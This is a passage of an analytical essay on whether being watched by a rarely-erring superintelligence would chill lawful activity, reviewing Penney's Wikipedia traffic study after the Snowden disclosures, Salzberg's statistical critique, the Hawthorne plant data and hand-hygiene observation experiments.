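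These figures describe a single check of the whole population. If the superintelligence judged everyone afresh each day and its errors were independent, even the lower rate would produce about 37 false alarms a year. Most would fall on people who work with AI, because the system is looking for secret AI projects. Suppose 2,000 people in the territory teach or study machine learning, and 900 of the 1,000 false alarms in the less accurate case fall on them. Each then has a 45 per cent chance of a false alarm, compared with an average of 0.01 per cent across the territory. In the more accurate case, with the same share, each faces a risk of about 1 in 22,000 per check.

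A superintelligence should be far better than a court or a police force at distinguishing teaching from conspiracy. If the lecturer fears only its mistakes, and knows how rare they are, being watched by it should inhibit him less than being watched by an error-prone human.

### What remains to fear from a watcher that hardly errs

Even if the superintelligence knows every item on the lecturer's reading list and every student's plans, it still has to interpret the rule and decide whether teaching people to train large models counts as helping to build a rival. It might decide such cases consistently, but by reasoning that nobody in the territory can follow. For the lecturer, a consistent rule that he can't predict is no better than a vague one. Penney cites 1984 work by John Calfee and Richard Craswell, who argued that people unsure of a legal standard may protect themselves by doing more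 than it requires.

It would help if the lecturer could get a binding ruling on his course in advance, but the guarantee in the running example forbids the superintelligence to advise anyone.

People would also find it hard to confirm that the superintelligence rarely errs. If it stopped a project and announced that the builders had broken the rules, they might say they were innocent, but guilty people say that too. If it kept its sources secret, outsiders might not be able to tell whether it made one mistake a century or one a week.

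*The wrong kind of information* (Kuvalekar, 2023) presents an economic model in which better evidence can make people too cautious. People in the model decide whether to undertake risky projects using some information that a court could later verify and some that it couldn't. Unbiased people want only the projects that are worthwhile on balance, while biased people want to go ahead with any project. If a project causes harm, the court uses the verifiable information to judge whether the person was biased, then sets the punishment. Improving the unverifiable information always makes the outcome more efficient, but improving the verifiable information may make it less efficient, because fear of punishment can discourage people from acting on what they know but can't prove.

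The lecturer has knowledge of this sort. After twenty years of teaching, he can tell that a student who asks alarming questions is merely curious, but nothing in his mail shows how he knows. If he expects the superintelligence to judge him by the record, he may turn away a student he trusts because her messages look bad. A more complete record could increase the pressure on him to do so. The analogy is loose, since the court in the model acts only after a project has caused harm, and a superintelligence might recognise good judgement better than a court does. Still, it suggests that a superintelligence that reads more of his mail would not necessarily judge him more fairly.

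An observer that understands people correctly can still expose them. Daniel Solove, another legal scholar whose work Penney discusses, extended the theory of chilling effects from legal punishment to privacy harms. People may hold back because they fear being embarrassed, blackmailed or put on a list of suspects. Solove's examples include the surveillance used to discredit and blackmail Martin Luther King Jr. This fear could grow as the observer becomes more accurate, because it would have more to reveal. The couple whose divorce the superintelligence read about have little reason to fear that it misunderstood them, but they still need to trust that it will never tell anyone.

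People who are watched also need to trust that the rules won't change. After Hong Kong's national security law took effect, according to a study that Daymude and colleagues cite, Twitter users there avoided sensitive topics in new posts and removed old ones that had become risky. Even if the superintelligence applies today's agreement perfectly, it may keep copies of everything, and a cautious person will then write letters with an eye to an agreement that parliament might accept thirty years from now. Hong Kong's users faced a government ready to punish them, so they may have reacted more strongly than people in the protected territory would.

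### Conformity without punishment

Penney argues that chilling effects are mostly acts of conformity, and that legal penalties and loss of privacy are secondary. In his account, someone who may be watched, and isn't sure how an act will look, does what he thinks other people would do in his place. Being watched is therefore enough to change his conduct even when he expects no harm, a case that fear can't explain.

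The theory draws on research into social norms, the shared rules about what behaviour other people accept and expect. Robert Ellickson, who studied ranchers in Shasta County, California, found that they settled disputes over straying cattle by neighbourly custom rather than by their rights under trespass law. They followed these customs partly for fear of gossip that would damage the family name. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence", in which people who think they hold a minority opinion keep it to themselves for fear of isolation. Their silence makes the majority look larger, so more people fall silent. In some experiments that Penney cites, even a picture of eyes made people behave more conventionally, though other researchers dispute how general the effect is.

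Michel Foucault analyzed surveillance through the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard might be watching at any moment. Inmates learn to discipline themselves, so the guard rarely needs to intervene. But a prison also has punishments, so the panopticon can't show whether inmates would discipline themselves if they were only watched.

A small change to the earlier model brings out the difference. Daymude and colleagues leave conformity to future work, so this version is only an illustration. Remove punishment entirely, and suppose that a watched person who acts at level a feels a discomfort of ½w(a − m)². Here m is the level that they consider normal, and w measures how much they mind standing out. Their payoff is

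β(1 − δ + a) − ½w(a − m)²

which is greatest at a = m + β/w. If β is 2, w is 10 and m is 0.1, everyone who would like to go beyond 0.3 stops at 0.3. Severity appears nowhere in the formula, so a promise never to punish makes no difference. And if people see others holding back and come to regard 0.05 as normal, the stopping point drops to 0.25, which could lower their idea of normal again.

Conformity can also add to what people do. In the self-censorship model, watching can only reduce the dissent people express, because nobody expresses more than they want to. Penney stresses that people under observation also produce conforming speech, and that where the local norm is abuse, they may produce more abuse. The lecturer might open his course on bridges by praising the agreement in words he would never have said in private. A count of cancelled courses would miss this praise, though the praise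 wouldn't prove that he was conforming. Norton (2025) observes in *Fear and Free Speech* that people who fear government punishment often express themselves differently as well as less.

Penney's main evidence against the older theories has a similar weakness. He found that visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell after the Snowden disclosures, although reading them was legal and he knew of no news reports of arrests for it. His conclusion that Schauer's theory can't explain the fall seems premature, because the theory concerns people who fear punishment for lawful acts, and a reader could easily have worried that an intelligence agency would mistake curiosity for planning an attack. Penney himself accepts that fear of a terrorism watch list would fit the result.

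The research on norms applies only partly to the territory. Shasta County's ranchers cared what their neighbours thought, and Noelle-Neumann's silent minorities feared isolation from the people around them. The superintelligence tells nobody what it reads, so the lecturer's colleagues learn nothing about him from it. His discomfort would have to come from what he imagines the superintelligence thinks of him, or from the habit of checking himself that comes with being watched.

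Psychologists distinguish conforming to win approval from conforming because others may know more, and his colleagues could still influence him in the second way. If three other lecturers drop their courses, he may conclude that they know something about the limit that he doesn't. This kind of conformity spreads a fear of error from person to person, and it should fade if the limit becomes clear.

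Penney also predicts that chilling effects grow as a threat becomes more personal, and accepts that deterrence matters more in such cases. A 2017 survey cited by Daymude and colleagues found more self-censorship in response to personal legal threats than to a general statute. A superintelligence can attend to each of ten million people separately, which would make its watching more personal than any government programme. It is unclear whether people would feel personally watched by a machine that never addresses them.

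### Sceptics, and a way to separate the explanations

The lecturer may be unusual, and most people may barely react to being watched. According to Penney, the law professor David Sklansky concluded in 2014 that there was little empirical evidence that surveillance chills people, although many scholars believed it did. In 2013, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, the US Supreme Court refused to accept claims of chilling as grounds for a lawsuit against government surveillance, calling the fears subjective and the injuries self-inflicted.

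Research on privacy gives the sceptics some support, since people who say they value privacy often give it up for small rewards. But other experiments found that people who start with more privacy act to keep it. Penney replies to the sceptics that a growing body of studies has moved the question from whether chilling effects exist to how they work. He also notes that in 2015 Margot Kaminski and Shane Witnov, who wrote about a "conforming effect" of surveillance, were still calling for research into which kinds of surveillance cause chilling.

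Sklansky complained that evidence was missing. People like the lecturer may still exist, but a theory of why watching chills people can't replace the missing measurement of how many it chills. The theories are more useful for working out what would bring the lecturer back to machine learning, and whether the same change would bring the engineer back to her cannery.

| Change | An engineer who fears punishment | A lecturer who fears a mistake | A lecturer who dislikes standing out |
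|---|---|---|---|
| The superintelligence proves that it can no longer stop or punish anyone | Builds the rival | Teaches the course, unless he fears exposure | Stays with bridge design |
| The superintelligence proves that it has stopped reading | Builds the rival if she expects nobody else to find it | Teaches the course | Teaches the course, unless caution has become a habit |
| The agreement lists exactly which courses are safe, and people trust the list | Leaves the cannery empty | Teaches the course | Teaches it only if the list changes what seems normal |
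| Respected colleagues teach the course for years without trouble | Leaves the cannery empty | Gradually returns to it | Gradually returns to it |

Only a trusted list or the example of colleagues helps a lecturer without also removing the restraint on the engineer. The superintelligence could agree to a list, but persuading anyone to teach from it would break its promise not to interfere. Some lecturers would have to start teaching from the list while they still had reason to be nervous.

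## What happened to Wikipedia and search traffic after the Snowden disclosures

To measure how many people react to surveillance as the lecturer did, researchers need a moment when beliefs about surveillance changed but the surveillance did not. June 2013 came close, because the programmes revealed that month were not new. On 6 June the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* published the first of the secret documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about the US National Security Agency (NSA). They described the collection of phone records and PRISM, a programme that drew on data from large internet companies. Stories over the following months covered emails, online chats and browsing histories.

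In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 87 per cent of US adults had heard something about the government collecting phone and internet communications, and 43 per cent had heard a lot. The effect of learning about the surveillance is hard to isolate, though, because some people had already suspected it, and the stories also started a public argument about terrorism and privacy, which could have affected what people read for reasons other than fear.

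### Forty-eight articles about terrorism

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) used the disclosures to test whether people had stopped looking up sensitive subjects on Wikipedia. He selected 48 English-language articles using the terrorism section of a keyword list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. They ranged from "dirty bomb", "car bomb" and "Al-Qaeda" to "Nigeria", "pirates" and "nationalism". He did not assume that readers knew about the list. The articles drew about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014, counting every page load, including repeat loads by the same person.

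To check that the subjects were sensitive, Penney paid 415 internet users to rate them from 1 to 5. Most of the subjects worried these users only mildly. The average rating was 1.95 for how likely they were to get into trouble if the government found out they had read about a subject, and 2.62 for how likely they were to avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring people online. On the second question, improvised explosive devices scored 3.46 and Nigeria 2.07.

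Penney first compared simple averages. The articles averaged 2,775,709 views a month before June 2013 and 2,249,095 afterwards. He reports a fall of 19.5 per cent, although the fall between these two averages is 19.0 per cent.

An average can fall because of a trend that began long before, so he also used an *interrupted time series*. This method fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it, then compares the two:

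views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since + error

Here β₀ is the level at the start and β₁ is the monthly growth before June 2013. The term "after" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so β₂ measures the sudden change, and β₃ measures the change in monthly growth afterwards. If surveillance had put readers off at once, β₂ would be negative, and if the effect had grown over time, β₃ would be negative too.

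Views of all 48 articles dropped suddenly by 995,085, over 30 per cent of the views in May, but the trend did not change significantly. The article on Hamas distorted this result because it drew 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, during the wars in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Without that article, the drop was 693,617 views, or just under 25 per cent, and the trend reversed. The other 47 articles had been gaining about 41,000 views a month before June and lost about 26,000 a month afterwards. Penney took the reversal as a sign of a long-term and possibly permanent chilling effect.

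More than a year after the disclosures, readership of the Hamas article rose to 17 times its usual level within a month. Penney suggests that people's desire to follow the war outweighed their caution, or that the war brought in new readers who cared less about surveillance. People may also feel safer looking up a subject when everyone else has an obvious reason to do the same.

### The rest of Wikipedia lost readers too

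Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 per cent in the same month. Fear of surveillance is unlikely to have reduced views of articles on subjects such as football, so most of the drop in views of the terrorism articles may have had nothing to do with the NSA. Subtracting the general fall leaves a drop of about 10 percentage points for the terrorism articles.

Penney also looked at three groups of articles whose traffic he expected surveillance not to affect. The first had 25 articles on domestic security, such as those on the Coast Guard and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The second had 34 on infrastructure, such as "airport" and "bridge". The third had the 26 most popular articles of 2012 to 2014, including "Facebook" and "Breaking Bad". None of the groups had a statistically significant drop in traffic in June or a significant change in trend. By contrast, traffic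 to the 30 terrorism articles that his raters found most sensitive fell by 26 per cent.

Two of these groups provide weaker evidence than they seem to. Views of the popular articles varied so much from month to month that Penney's estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 30 per cent to a rise of about 15 per cent. His estimate for the security articles is about as imprecise. When he removed two erratic articles from the security group, the estimate became more precise and showed that views of the remaining 23 had fallen by about 19 per cent. He describes this fall as statistically insignificant in the text, but lists it as significant in his table, with a p-value of 0.010. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if nothing had really changed.) The fall was no longer significant when he allowed for the similarity between neighbouring months.

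Penney later repeated the comparison with all of Wikipedia using better-matched data. The size of the effect depends heavily on which comparison is used.

| Terrorism articles | Compared with | Fall in terrorism articles | Fall in comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47, without Hamas | All English Wikipedia, including phones | 25% | 15% | 10 |
| 47, without Hamas | All English Wikipedia, desktop only | 23% | 16% | 7 |
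| 31 most sensitive | All English Wikipedia, desktop only | 26% | 16% | 10 |
| 30 most sensitive | 23 domestic security articles | 26% | 19% | 7 |
| 30 most sensitive | 34 infrastructure articles | 26% | 2% | 24 |

The effect looks much larger when measured against the infrastructure articles than in any other comparison. These articles are also an odd basis for estimating what would have happened without the disclosures, since their views barely changed in a month when Wikipedia as a whole lost about a seventh of its views.

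### The dispute in court

These figures became evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union sued the NSA on behalf of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and eight other organisations. They objected to "Upstream" surveillance, in which the agency taps the internet's main cables. That October a judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the surveillance was legal. He ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires whoever sues to have suffered an injury.

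The case later returned to the same court, and in December 2018 Wikimedia submitted a new version of the study, Penney (2018), in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine it. Salzberg criticised the study in February 2019, Penney replied on 8 March, and Salzberg answered two weeks later. Legal standing concerns who may sue, so even a final ruling on it would not necessarily settle whether readers stayed away, and the statistical arguments have to be judged on their own merits.

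Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, argued that the June 2013 disclosures can't have caused the decline in views of the terrorism articles, because it began in May. Views had peaked in April, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. Penney's model could not detect the earlier start because it allowed for only one break and placed it in June.

Suppose, for example, that an article draws 100 views every month for 32 months, except that a bombing raises the figure to 200 in April 2013 and 150 in May. In June, readership simply returns to normal. Penney's method would fit a rising line to the months before June, because the two high months come at the end of that period. The line would project about 133 views for June, so the actual 100 would appear as a statistically significant shortfall of 25 per cent.

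The real April peak was spread over many articles, most of which had little to do with Boston, so it may not have distorted the result this much. But several of the most sensitive articles, such as those on car bombs and improvised explosive devices, covered subjects people would look up after a bombing.

By Salzberg's account, Penney replied by comparing his model with others that placed the break in a different month, and found that June fitted best. Salzberg objected that Penney's method of comparison, which leaves out parts of the data in turn, doesn't suit time-series data. He also pointed out that some of the models Penney treated as separate were the same model, one using total views and the other average views. His better objection is that every model compared had a single break and left out news events and the seasons, so June could fit best even if all the models were poor.

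The seasons matter because students use Wikipedia less in summer. A Wikimedia employee testified to this, but Penney saw no reason to expect large seasonal effects in these articles. Comparing the articles with all of Wikipedia removes only the summer dip they share with it, so an extra dip would remain if students read about Iraq, nationalism and terrorism mainly for coursework.

### Were there 47 declines or a few?

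Salzberg also objected to adding the articles together, because a total can hide large differences between articles and a few popular ones can dominate it. He ran Penney's model on the 47 articles separately instead of on their total. The estimated drop was the same, an average of 14,758 views per article, but its p-value rose from less than 0.001 to 0.077, so it was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard of 0.05.

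This is less damaging than it sounds, because the model in this form treats permanent differences in readership between articles as unexplained noise. Salzberg's own check found that these differences made up about 93 per cent of the noise. If the model gave each article its own normal level, the margin of error would shrink to less than a third of its size, and the drop would easily be significant again. But that margin would be too small, because a single news event can change the readership of many articles in the same month. Salzberg accepts that the model he ran on separate articles is also incorrect, and he doesn't offer a better one.

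He also calculated the median, the number of views that half the articles exceed each month. A few very popular articles can't lower it much. In June the median fell by about 3,300 views, roughly a fifth of the projected level (p = 0.019). The decline was therefore fairly widespread, even if views of individual articles changed in very different ways. For the 31 most sensitive articles, the fall in the median was not significant, but it became significant when he excluded an article whose figures looked like an error.

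Salzberg's objection to the comparison groups is stronger. To show what would have happened without the disclosures, a comparison group should have followed the same trend in readership as the terrorism articles before June 2013. But the infrastructure articles were losing readers while the terrorism articles were gaining them. Penney picked the popular articles after the period was over, which was a further problem. The list included "Deaths in 2014", which almost nobody had looked at in 2012.

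Salzberg also complained that nothing in the study tied the decline to Upstream rather than to other NSA programmes or British surveillance. This objection mattered in the lawsuit, which challenged only Upstream, but it matters much less for the ten million people in the territory. The question there is whether people behave differently when they believe they are being watched, whichever programme they have in mind.

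### Phones and the supposed long-term decline

Penney's data covered only visits from desktop browsers. Phones accounted for about 12 per cent of Wikipedia views in January 2012 and 32 per cent by August 2014. An article with a steady readership would have lost about 23 per cent of its desktop views over that period as its readers changed devices.

The shift to phones explains little of the sudden drop in June, but it helps explain the change in trend. Desktop views of the whole encyclopaedia fell by 16 per cent that month, and total views including phones fell by 15 per cent. Total views of English Wikipedia kept growing after June 2013, but desktop views went from growing by about 71 million a month to falling by about 20 million, a reversal like that of the terrorism articles.

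Penney answered that the change was much sharper for the 31 most sensitive articles than for desktop Wikipedia as a whole. Views of those articles had grown by about 6 per cent a month and then shrank by about 2 per cent a month, while desktop views had grown by about 1 per cent and then shrank by about 0.2 per cent. But the April peak would have made the earlier growth look steeper, and a fixed list of topics tends to lose readers as the news changes. Salzberg notes that the list of keywords dated from 2011 and did not include ISIS, which became prominent in 2014.

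He also extended the data to 2018, with a rough correction for phones in the earlier years. Average and median views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their 2012 to 2014 level, and they declined somewhat only in mid-2017. Views peaked clearly around the times of major terrorist attacks in the United States and Europe. These figures contradict the idea that readers kept leaving the articles, but they don't prove that the chill had ended, because readership might have been even higher if nobody had heard of the NSA programmes. Penney's original article had left open whether the decline continued, since its data stopped in August 2014.

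### Google, Bing and Tor

If people were avoiding sensitive subjects, their searches should have changed too. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker looked for this change before Penney did his study, and he borrowed much of his design from them. They used the same government list to track Google searches before and after June 2013. Penney reports that, in a 2015 version of their paper, they found a 5 per cent fall in searches for privacy-sensitive terms. In his court declaration, he gives 4 per cent for the version published in 2017.

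The Google figures also have weaknesses. Google releases only adjusted data on a scale from 0 to 100, so nobody outside the company can count the missing searches. The study ended in mid-December 2013, and some people may have run the same searches on another search engine. Salzberg adds that when Marthews and Tucker controlled for more variables in one analysis, the effect seemed to shrink and was no longer statistically significant.

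Sören Preibusch studied searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity. According to Penney, Preibusch found that people's behaviour changed right after the disclosures, but that the new privacy behaviours "faded quickly". His data ran from May 2013 to January 2014, and he acknowledged that Bing's users may differ from other people.

Preibusch's result doesn't directly contradict Penney's, because taking steps to protect one's privacy is different from avoiding a subject. Someone might try Tor for a week, find it slow and give it up, but still prefer not to read about car bombs. Preibusch's result is, however, a reason not to assume that an early reaction will last.

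### What people told researchers

The effect looks much larger in surveys than in the traffic data. PEN America, an association of writers, surveyed 520 American writers in October 2013. Penney reports that 28 per cent of them had cut back on or avoided certain online activities for fear of surveillance, and that 16 per cent had avoided searches or websites that might look controversial or suspicious. In a later PEN survey of 772 writers in 50 countries, 34 per cent of those in free countries had avoided, or seriously considered avoiding, a topic for fear of government surveillance.

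The general public reported milder reactions. In a Pew survey of 475 American adults around the end of 2014, a quarter of those who knew about the programmes said they had changed how they used technology at least somewhat. In another Pew survey, 86 per cent were willing to discuss the Snowden story in person, but only 42 per cent on social media. This gap isn't necessarily due to the NSA, because people also avoid political arguments in front of relatives and employers.

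Penney later asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would respond to possible government surveillance. Seventy-eight per cent thought they would be more careful about what they searched for, and 62 per cent thought they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online.

These are self-reports, and people tend to exaggerate their concern for privacy compared with what they do. Someone who reports being more careful might only reword one search a year. But the surveys also cover behaviour that Wikipedia page views miss, such as a writer dropping a subject from her emails. Writing under one's own name may feel riskier than reading an encyclopaedia. In interviews by Andrea Forte and colleagues, also cited by Penney, one Wikipedia editor described holding back from adding references to the article on Edward Snowden, in case someone traced the edits to them.

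### How large an effect is left

The evidence for a lasting decline is weak, because readers were shifting to phones, the list of articles was ageing, and views recovered in later years. The evidence for a sudden drop in June is stronger. The drop appears in the median article as well as the total, and it was larger than the drop in Wikipedia as a whole. Simple averages, which depend much less on how a line fits the spring of 2013, also show a larger drop for the terrorism articles. Desktop views of all English Wikipedia were about 12 per cent lower after the disclosures than before, while views of the 47 terrorism articles were about 21 per cent lower.

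If fear of surveillance caused the drop, the articles that Penney's raters found most sensitive should have lost the most traffic. Traffic to the 31 most sensitive articles fell by 26 per cent in June. Subtracting them from the 47 leaves 16 milder articles, including those on Iraq, Nigeria, nationalism and pirates, and traffic to these fell by about 21 per cent, only 4 or 5 points less. Few people are likely to have feared reading about subjects such as pirates, and whatever reduced traffic to the milder articles probably affected the sensitive ones too. Some of the gap could be due to the Boston bombing, which had sent readers to the articles about bombs in April.

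A reasonable estimate is that the disclosures reduced reading of sensitive articles by a few per cent for at least some months, though a drop of ten per cent or no effect at all is also possible. The Google studies suggest an effect of similar size, but they share Penney's list of subjects and his choice of June, so they are not fully independent evidence.

It is hard to know what this means for a territory watched by a superintelligence. Wikipedia's readers may have had more to fear than the lecturer does, because the NSA belonged to a government that could arrest them, while the superintelligence rarely errs. But most of them could assume that nobody would notice them among millions of others, whereas the lecturer would be teaching under his own name, on a subject close to the one thing the agreement forbids.

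The disclosures were also a surprise, and the studies measured the jump in people's belief that they were being watched. They could not measure how much reading people had given up before June 2013 because they suspected surveillance. The people of the territory have known about the superintelligence since they signed the agreement, so there would be no comparable date on which to look for a drop in reading.

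An average can also hide who holds back. A 5 per cent fall in views could mean that everyone read slightly less or that one reader in twenty stopped reading. If the territory would have offered 800 evening courses on machine learning without the watching, a 5 per cent fall would mean 40 fewer courses. That would be a modest loss for ten million people, unless those 40 were the only courses on how the most advanced systems work.

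## What experiments and long-run studies show about being watched

News of the NSA's programmes reached Wikipedia's readers all at once, so Penney had no similar group of readers who hadn't heard it. Experiments can include such a comparison. Researchers send an observer into one room but not another, or into the same room only on some days, and count what people do. They mostly count minor acts, such as cleaning one's hands or dropping a coin in a box, and the observers are ordinary people, cameras or even posters. But these experiments come closer than studies of reactions to news to isolating an *observer effect*, a change in behaviour caused by knowing one is being observed. Many researchers call it the Hawthorne effect, after the factory where it supposedly first appeared.

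### The factory behind the name

In 1924 the US National Research Council set out to learn whether better lighting would make workers more productive at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago, which made telephone equipment. In the textbook story, output supposedly rose every time the experimenters changed the lighting, even when they dimmed it, and kept rising when they restored the original poor lighting. Light couldn't explain this, so people concluded that the workers were responding to the attention.

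For decades nobody could check the Hawthorne story because the data had disappeared. Levitt and List found the data in archives in Milwaukee and Boston and analysed them. In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009), they called the existing descriptions of the pattern "entirely fictional", and they kept that verdict in the 2011 journal version.

The experiments covered three rooms of women who assembled switches and wound coils of wire. In the first winter, output in all three rooms rose to about 10 per cent above its starting level, then slipped back when the experiments paused in April, as the legend would predict. In the second year, the experimenters changed the lights in only one room. Output there peaked at around 20 per cent above the starting level, but it also rose in the other two rooms. Output in all three rooms fell again that summer, so the season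 probably explains the first year's fall as well.

An even simpler explanation for the supposed jump after each change is that engineers altered the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so every change took effect on a Monday. Output was very low on Saturdays and always rose on Mondays, by just as much when the lights had stayed the same. Once Levitt and List allowed for the weather, the day of the week, holidays and faulty materials, they found no significant response on the day of a change or the day after.

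Two weaker signs of an effect remain. Output was 3 to 4 per cent higher while experiments were under way than before they began, even after allowing for long-run trends and the amount of light. But the difference vanished when Levitt and List compared only days in the same room, month and year. The workers also seemed to respond slightly more to artificial light, which they knew the experimenters controlled, than to daylight. Even so, a typical change in artificial light went with a rise in output of less than 1 per cent.

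Even a clear result would have been hard to apply to the ten million people in the territory. The company recorded output in the two rooms where the lights stayed the same, so the women there may have felt just as closely observed as those in the first room. The experiment therefore compares people whose surroundings kept changing with people whose work was only measured. A difference between them could come from novelty or from managers' interest in the project, and a superintelligence that only reads would provide neither.

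### Nineteen deliberate tests

Researchers kept using the Hawthorne effect mainly to explain puzzling results. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of posters and leaflets promoting flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose in both groups, although public health data indicated a fall, and the researchers wondered whether taking part in the trial had been enough to cause the rise. It may have been, but an unexpected result can have many causes.

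In *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) looked only for studies designed to measure the effect. They found 19, all but one in health research. Twelve gave statistically significant evidence of some effect, five clearly showed none, and two were probably too small to show whether there was one.

Fourteen of the studies recorded whether people did something, so McCambridge and colleagues could combine them into an *odds ratio*. The odds of an act are the chance that someone does it divided by the chance that they don't, and the ratio divides the odds with observation by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The overall ratio was 1.17, and for the eight studies in which people knew they were being observed or studied it was 1.21, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.41. A ratio of 1.21 would raise the share of people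 who do something from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent, or from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent.

The five randomised trials in this calculation, which have the most reliable design, gave 1.06, with a margin of error that included no effect. The four observational studies gave 1.29. The trials' better methods might explain the gap, but so might the people studied, since all the observational studies concerned health workers on the job and none of the trials did.

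In their review, McCambridge and colleagues doubt that there is a single Hawthorne effect. The usual explanation is that people guess what the researchers expect and conform to it. Many of the studies that found an effect fit this explanation, but so do many that found none, and the reviewers could not explain why. They conclude only that taking part in research sometimes changes behaviour, by an amount that depends heavily on what people are doing and where.

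### Cleaning hands in front of an auditor

Hand hygiene is one task on which being watched has a large effect. Hospitals send auditors onto the wards to see how often staff clean their hands, and have long suspected that staff do it more when an auditor is there. Electronic dispensers make it possible to test this, because they record every use of soap or hand rub whether or not an auditor is present.

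Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, recorded every use of the dispensers in two hospital units for eight months and tracked the auditors' movements. Staff used each dispenser within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour. The researchers compared this rate with three baselines. At the same moment, staff used dispensers out of the auditor's sight 1.48 times an hour, so a busy hour can't explain the difference. In the previous week, they had used the dispensers that were now in sight 1.07 times an hour, so a convenient location can't explain it either. In the last few minutes before the auditor arrived, the rate was 1.50, so the rise came after the arrival. Against all three baselines, staff used the dispensers about 2.5 to 3.5 times as often when an auditor was in sight, whereas the invented evening courses in the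 territory gave a different answer for each baseline.

The increase appeared in hallways where staff could see an auditor, but Srigley and colleagues found no significant change inside patients' rooms.

*Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026), a paper on recording medical emergencies, quotes these figures, 3.75 and 1.48, but wrongly credits them to *Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance* (Hagel, Reischke and colleagues, 2015). That paper reports a separate experiment in an intensive care unit in Jena, Germany.

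The observer in Jena was a medical student who stayed in a four-bed room for two hours at a time, told the nurses in charge that she was observing hand hygiene, and gave nobody any feedback. Over 48 sessions, staff used the dispensers about 21 times an hour while she was in the room and about 8 times an hour during the rest of the same shifts. She counted roughly 11 occasions per patient per hour when staff should have cleaned their hands. By that measure, they did so nearly half the time when she was there and less than a fifth of the time when she wasn't. Hagel and colleagues couldn't rule out that the workload differed between the two periods, but it would have had to differ a great deal to explain the gap.

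The Jena result is hard to explain by fear of penalties, because the observer was a student who gave no feedback and had very little power to punish anyone. It fits better with Penney's idea that people under observation do what they think others expect of them, though some staff may have assumed that her notes would reach their managers. Either way, people changed their conduct in front of someone who took no action against them, so a superintelligence could not rely on its own inaction to prevent a similar effect.

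The observer's standing may also matter. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, repeated the experiment in another German intensive care unit. Staff followed the rules 70 per cent of the time in front of a trained student. A well-known hygiene specialist had audited the same unit over the years and consistently recorded between 80 and 85 per cent. They observed at different times, so other things may have changed, but staff could easily have made more effort for the specialist.

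Rahe and colleagues found a smaller increase than earlier researchers. Staff cleaned their hands 3.9 times per patient per hour during the observations, compared with 2.6 times in the same rooms on other days. Rahe and colleagues describe the difference as a 24 per cent reduction and estimate the true compliance rate at about 53 per cent. But 2.6 is a third less than 3.9, which would put the true rate nearer 47 per cent.

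People took about the same amount of hand rub each time, 2.91 millilitres during the observations and 2.81 on other days. Rahe and colleagues suggest that pressing the lever two or three times is a habit that takes no effort. People also have less reason to change what an observer isn't counting, and the student was noting whether they cleaned their hands, not how much hand rub they used.

The effect of being watched varies with the people and the setting. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compares about 3,000 matched pairs of open and secret observations in a teaching hospital. Compliance was 78 per cent when staff knew about the observer and 55 per cent when they didn't. The gap was 30 percentage points for nurses but only 11 for physicians, and it was much wider in outpatient clinics than in intensive care. Hagel and colleagues cite an earlier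 study in which observation raised compliance from 79 to 98 per cent in the most diligent units, but only from 40 to 47 per cent in lax ones. If that pattern held in the territory, watching would most affect people who already took the rules seriously, whom the superintelligence has least need to influence.

The figures for secret observation may also be too high. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, hospital staff describe recognising the auditors and warning colleagues. One infection specialist recalled a nurse going into a room and saying, "they're out there observing. Wash your hands." When the hospital brought in students as unfamiliar observers, staff took about a month to recognise them. Staff who had spotted a supposedly secret observer would have behaved better than usual, so the real effect of open observation could be larger than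 the comparison suggests.

The teaching hospital's figures of 78 and 55 per cent correspond to an odds ratio of about 2.9, far above the 1.21 that McCambridge and colleagues calculated for observation in general. Staff may respond unusually strongly to being watched for hand hygiene because they know exactly what the auditor wants to see, they already know how to do it, and it takes a few seconds. The engineer also knows exactly what the superintelligence is looking for, and she can comply by doing nothing. The lecturer has no such clear instruction. The hospital results are therefore better evidence that open verification makes people keep a well-known rule than that it deters them from things the rule allows.

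### Pictures of eyes

Hospital staff reacted to a real observer. Other experiments have tested whether people also react to a picture of eyes. If they do, some of the response to being watched must be a reflex, which might persist however firmly the watcher promised to leave people alone.

*Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) combined experiments on whether pictures of eyes make people give more money. In a typical experiment, participants receive some money and decide how much to share with a stranger or a charity, with or without a picture of eyes in view. The pictures made no significant difference to how much people gave (26 experiments, 2,732 participants) or to whether they gave anything at all (27 experiments, 19,512 participants), according to Northover's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

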